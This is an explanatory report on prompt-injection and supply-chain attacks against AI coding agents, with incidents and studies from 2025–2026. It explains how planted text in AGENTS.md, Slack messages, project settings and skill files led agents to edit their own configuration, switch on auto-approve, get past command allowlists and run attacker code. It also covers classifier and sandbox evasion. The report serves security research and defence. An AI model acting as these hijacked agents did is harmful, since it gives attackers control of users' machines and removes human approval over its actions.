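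The firm's usage figures are harder to rely on. Forever Security says in one place that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads. Elsewhere it makes a much weaker claim, that half of the companies it measured had employees running such assistants. Its customers are companies, so even the stronger claim could be true if only one employee in each did this. David could not check the numbers. Forever Security sells a defence, so it has a reason to present the danger as widespread, and its report page includes a form for booking a sales demonstration.

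The installation command relied on a macOS service, but David says the campaign behind function-color delivers malware to Windows. It is unclear what the package would have done on the customer's machine if nothing had stopped it.

Forever Security claims there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as intended. But a vendor could refuse to treat the Downloads folder as a trusted project, or require a person's approval before an agent edits its own machine-wide settings. Neither change would stop agents from reading instruction files in real projects. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) found no public reply from OpenAI or Anthropic as of 2 November.

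### Malware in project folders and a backdoored extension

Google had described a related practice in September 2026. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) summarizes the company's report on UNC6780, Google's label for a criminal group that tampers with open-source packages for money. The group's password-stealing malware, Dustmaker, adds or alters files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use, reportedly to blend in with a developer's normal files and avoid detection. This is weaker evidence of hijacking than the AGENTS.md case, because a file can be in an assistant's folder without giving the assistant any instructions.

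The group also collects logins for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Google expects imitators, partly because the malware's code is now public.

Some attacks on coding tools don't use the agent. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available on Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. The malicious code ran as soon as the extension loaded. It sent the attacker details such as the computer's name and the user's email address, and tried to set up remote access to the machine. The remote access setup failed on most Macs and Windows computers because it required administrator rights.

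This was conventional malware and contained no prompt. The tampered copy appeared under Anthropic's verified account on the marketplace, and an Anthropic employee said that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload it. By 2 November neither company had explained how. Installing the next version did not remove what the malware had left behind, so affected users also had to clean their machines.

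## Research findings: planted text that makes coding tools run commands

Researchers have published far more ways to hijack a coding agent than anyone has seen attackers use. They demonstrated the flaws below on machines and accounts they controlled, so the results show what was possible in a particular version of a product, not how many users were affected. The flaws differ mainly in which safeguard failed, which also determines what can fix them.

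### Agents that could edit their own settings

A coding agent needs to write files, and its settings are stored in files. If planted text gets the agent to change those settings, the attacker may be able to turn off a check or add a program for the editor to start.

*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes a flaw in Cursor that let planted text make the tool run commands. Abu's team at the security company Aim named the flaw CurXecute. Its public identifier is CVE-2025-54135, and its severity score is 8.6 out of 10.

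The attack requires a developer who has connected Cursor to an MCP server that brings in outside text, such as one for the chat service Slack. The attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel. When Cursor fetches the message through the server, the text enters the prompt and leads the model to "improve" mcp.json, the file that lists Cursor's MCP servers and the command that starts each one. The model proposes a new entry containing the attacker's command.

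Cursor then saved the proposed edit to disk immediately, though it should have waited for the developer's decision. It also started any new server in the file without asking, so the command ran before the developer could click "reject". In Abu's demonstration the command only created an empty file, but one that copied passwords would have run the same way.

Aim reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a patch the next day. Users did not get the patch until version 1.3 came out on 29 July, according to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Fixed Flaw Allowing Attackers to Run Commands* (2025).

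The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), describes a narrower problem. Cursor asked before editing an existing settings file of this kind in a project, but not before creating one, so the attack needed a project with no mcp.json. The record lists 1.3.9 as the first fixed version, which is the safer version to rely on. An assessment attached to it on 5 August 2025 lists no exploitation. Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, presents the flaw as a danger only "if chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability". That is accurate but not very reassuring, since any agent that reads strangers' messages may be open to prompt injection.

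GitHub Copilot had a similar weakness, CVE-2025-53773, with a severity score of 7.8. Copilot could change a project's VS Code settings without asking, including one that turned on auto-approve mode. Planted text could therefore make Copilot turn off its approval prompts and then run a command. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as Embrace The Red, reported this in June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in August.

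Kiro, Amazon's AI code editor, could also run code through changes to its own settings or MCP files, even in "Supervised" mode, where it was supposed to ask first. Version 0.1.42, which AWS released on 1 August 2025, requires confirmation in Supervised mode, but Kiro still doesn't ask in Autopilot mode. AWS says an attacker would need "local system access" to plant the instructions, which would rule out most strangers. But the researcher called the finding indirect prompt injection in its title, and that usually requires only getting text into something the agent reads.

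A year later, researchers at the Black Hat conference showed that an attacker could make a prompt injection in Codex persist by getting it written into AGENTS.md. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that OpenAI responded by tightening its repository workflows and documenting AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. That warning doesn't change how the agent handles the file, and in October Codex still followed Forever Security's planted AGENTS.md in most tests.

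### Commands that ran without approval

Coding tools run some commands without asking the user first because the commands seem harmless. Amazon Q Developer did this with `find` and `grep`, which search files, and `echo`, which prints text. But some options make these commands do much more, and planted text could exploit those options to run an attacker's code. In some cases, invisible characters could disguise the command.

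AWS began requiring confirmation for these commands on 17 July 2025, in version 1.22.0 of the language server, a component of the Q plugins. It released the extension with the wiper prompt the same day. Version 1.24.0, released on 29 July, extended the requirement to `ping` and `dig`, which test network connections and look up internet addresses. An attacker could use the lookups to send information off the machine.

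AWS published its bulletin on these flaws, AWS-2025-019, on 7 October, without severity scores. According to AWS, the first flaw required "an open chat session and intentional access to a malicious file". These conditions are real but don't protect users much, because people use the product by opening a chat, and a developer asking about an unfamiliar project can't know which file is malicious. The second flaw required the developer to accept a suggestion that came from planted text, which is a somewhat stricter condition.

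Google's Gemini CLI had a related problem in how it checked its allowlist. The security company Tracebit found it in June 2025, two days after Google launched the product, and published the details in July. If the user had allowed a harmless command for the session, Gemini CLI could accept a longer line that began with that command and also contained something hostile. Its display could hide the hostile part. Google gave the bug its highest priority and fixed it in version 0.1.14 on 25 July. The company also pointed out that the tool offers sandboxes and shows a constant warning to anyone working without one.

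In August 2026, after the fix, researchers showed another way around Gemini CLI's restrictions that could expose credentials, according to eSecurity Planet. Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and changed what the program trusts when it runs unattended.

AWS's fix for Amazon Q was to add more approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on such prompts with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

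The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. Anthropic also published the result to argue for replacing prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the gap is large. Adding a prompt nominally fixes a flaw, but if people miss most dangerous commands, many users will remain exposed.

### Old editor features that an agent can trigger

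Code editors have long had features that start programs or fetch files according to a project's settings. For example, a setting might specify which program checks the code for errors. This was reasonably safe as long as a person wrote the settings. An agent that can edit the settings gives an attacker a way to use these features without direct access to the user's computer.

Security researcher Ari Marzouk spent about six months looking for such combinations and published the results in December 2025 as *IDEsaster* (an IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with built-in tools). Marzouk reported more than 30 flaws in over ten products, including Copilot, Cursor, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code and JetBrains' Junie. Vendors and other bodies assigned 24 CVEs. Some flaws let an attacker run commands, while others only leaked data.

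In the typical case, planted text leads the model to edit a file with an ordinary file-editing tool, and an old editor feature then acts on the changed file. In CurXecute and the Copilot flaw, by contrast, the agent changed its own settings. A vendor could lock down all of the agent's settings and still be open to Marzouk's attacks, because the dangerous feature belongs to the underlying editor. Several products share that editor, so one old feature can create flaws in many of them.

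Marzouk's most quoted result is that 100% of the tested applications were vulnerable, meaning that each had at least one flaw. This is impressive given that the sample included the market leaders. But Marzouk chose the products, so the figure does not estimate the share of all coding tools that are vulnerable. It also does not mean that every attack worked on every product, or that a model would follow the planted text every time.

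Vendors' replies varied. Several issued patches, and Anthropic dealt with the issue in Claude Code through a security warning.

A similar problem turned up in September 2026 in Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that could let Git settings in a project from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four of the flaws had no patch at publication.

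### A repair step that ran the attacker's code

Approval rules and locked settings don't help much if the harmful command looks like part of the job. In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated this on Claude Code in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. They work with 0DIN, Mozilla's program that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems.

The researchers built a small project with ordinary setup notes and asked Claude Code to get it running. Claude Code installed what the project needed, tried to use it and got an error message saying that the user had to run a setup command first, so it ran the command. The setup script fetched a value from the internet and executed it, which gave the researchers an interactive connection to the machine with the developer's permissions. The developer saw two routine lines of output.

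Neither the notes nor the error message contained an instruction to ignore the user. A competent programmer would probably have run the suggested setup command, so a model trained to spot suspicious instructions had little to detect.

The repository did not contain the hostile command, which the attacker kept elsewhere and could change at any time. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore say that the repository contained no malicious code, and they claim that every file "passes review". That second claim is too strong, because the setup script had a line that ran whatever it received from the internet, and an experienced reviewer would probably question that line. A developer who typed the setup command by hand would also have lost control of the machine. The agent made things worse mainly by running the command without anyone reading the script.

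They don't name the model, the approval settings or the number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often. They also don't include a response from Anthropic. They propose that agents show the user what a setup command will actually run, including the contents of any script and anything it downloads. That would help careful users, but Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts suggests that others may not read a longer prompt.

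### Flaws that need no persuaded model

In all the cases so far, except perhaps the Git flaws, the model has to propose something that helps the attacker. Other flaws involve only the program around the model. CVE-2026-12957, for example, arose because Amazon Q automatically loaded settings from a project.

Plugin4Shell, which the security company AIR published on 17 September 2026, affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, all of which let users install plugins from public marketplaces. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one reviewed snapshot so that the plugin's owner can't swap in hostile code after the review. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned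 to the reviewed snapshot.

AIR rates the flaw as high severity and calls it "zero-click" because a user who already has the plugin needn't do anything more. The attacker needs control of the repository, which may not be hard to get. AIR says its earlier research covered 925 skills (packaged instructions for agents) that were hijacked through their repositories. That research is hard to reconcile with AIR's description of Plugin4Shell as the "first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem". AIR sells a marketplace that it says was not affected.

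*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product. The fix is a small change that makes the agent compare the downloaded code with the pin and stop if they don't match.

### How often the attacks succeed

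Published success rates range from zero to 96%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers tested.

*Your AI, My Shell*, an early systematic study, tested 314 attacks on Cursor and Copilot and reported success rates of up to 84%. The attacks arrived through outside material such as coding rule files, which tell an editor how to write a project's code. Limiting the commands an editor could run didn't fully solve the problem, because the researchers could have the agent write the malicious command into the project's code for someone to run later. The study dates from September 2025, so its success rates are now mostly of historical interest.

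Success rates have remained high in some newer tests. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) describes an August 2026 test by Yang and colleagues of 2,826 hostile skill files. The attacks succeeded 95.5–96.1% of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6–74.0% on Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. But agents are supposed to follow skill files, as they are rule files, so these tests measure what happens after an attacker has got text into a trusted place. Getting an agent to obey a stranger's web page is harder.

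Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test planted-text attacks on Claude Code and Codex. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. Claude Code ran in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review on and 19.03% with full access.

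The Claude models did almost as well without auto mode. With permission checks bypassed, the attacks' average success rate was 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. Nearly all of the resistance therefore came from the models, and this test can't show how much the classifier adds.

Anthropic discloses several other limits. Trajectory Labs optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who tuned the text against the current model might do better. It also used its own browser connection, without the safeguards in either company's browser product. OpenAI had updated its automatic review by the time the results came out. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find what the classifier would miss. The classifier initially missed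 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 running in auto mode less than three weeks after Anthropic announced that the mode would become the default. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports success in up to 80% of attempts, starting from a request to summarize a web page. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the underlying counts: the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of another attack succeeded in three of five and four of five. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and Rehberger warned against reading the figures as a general rate.

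The result means that Anthropic's zero applies only to attacks like those in the fixed set that Trajectory Labs tested. It doesn't contradict the zero, because Rehberger built one attack for this particular target. The model wrote a reasonable program of its own, and files the attacker had supplied caused that program to run hostile code. The attack therefore didn't depend on the model obeying hostile text, which is why Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agrees with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection. A filter that looks for planted instructions could easily miss it.

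Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. That is a weak answer for a feature Anthropic promotes as safer than manual review, particularly because in a few runs Claude noticed the hostile process and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

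AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a working exploit against Claude Code and Codex when they are set up to look for security flaws in code. The exploit works with models as recent as Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

Like NVIDIA, Rehberger recommends isolating unattended agents and limiting their network access. Rehberger and Willison would also keep cloud credentials and server keys out of the sandbox. However, *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that researchers had found ways out of the sandboxes used by leading coding agents.
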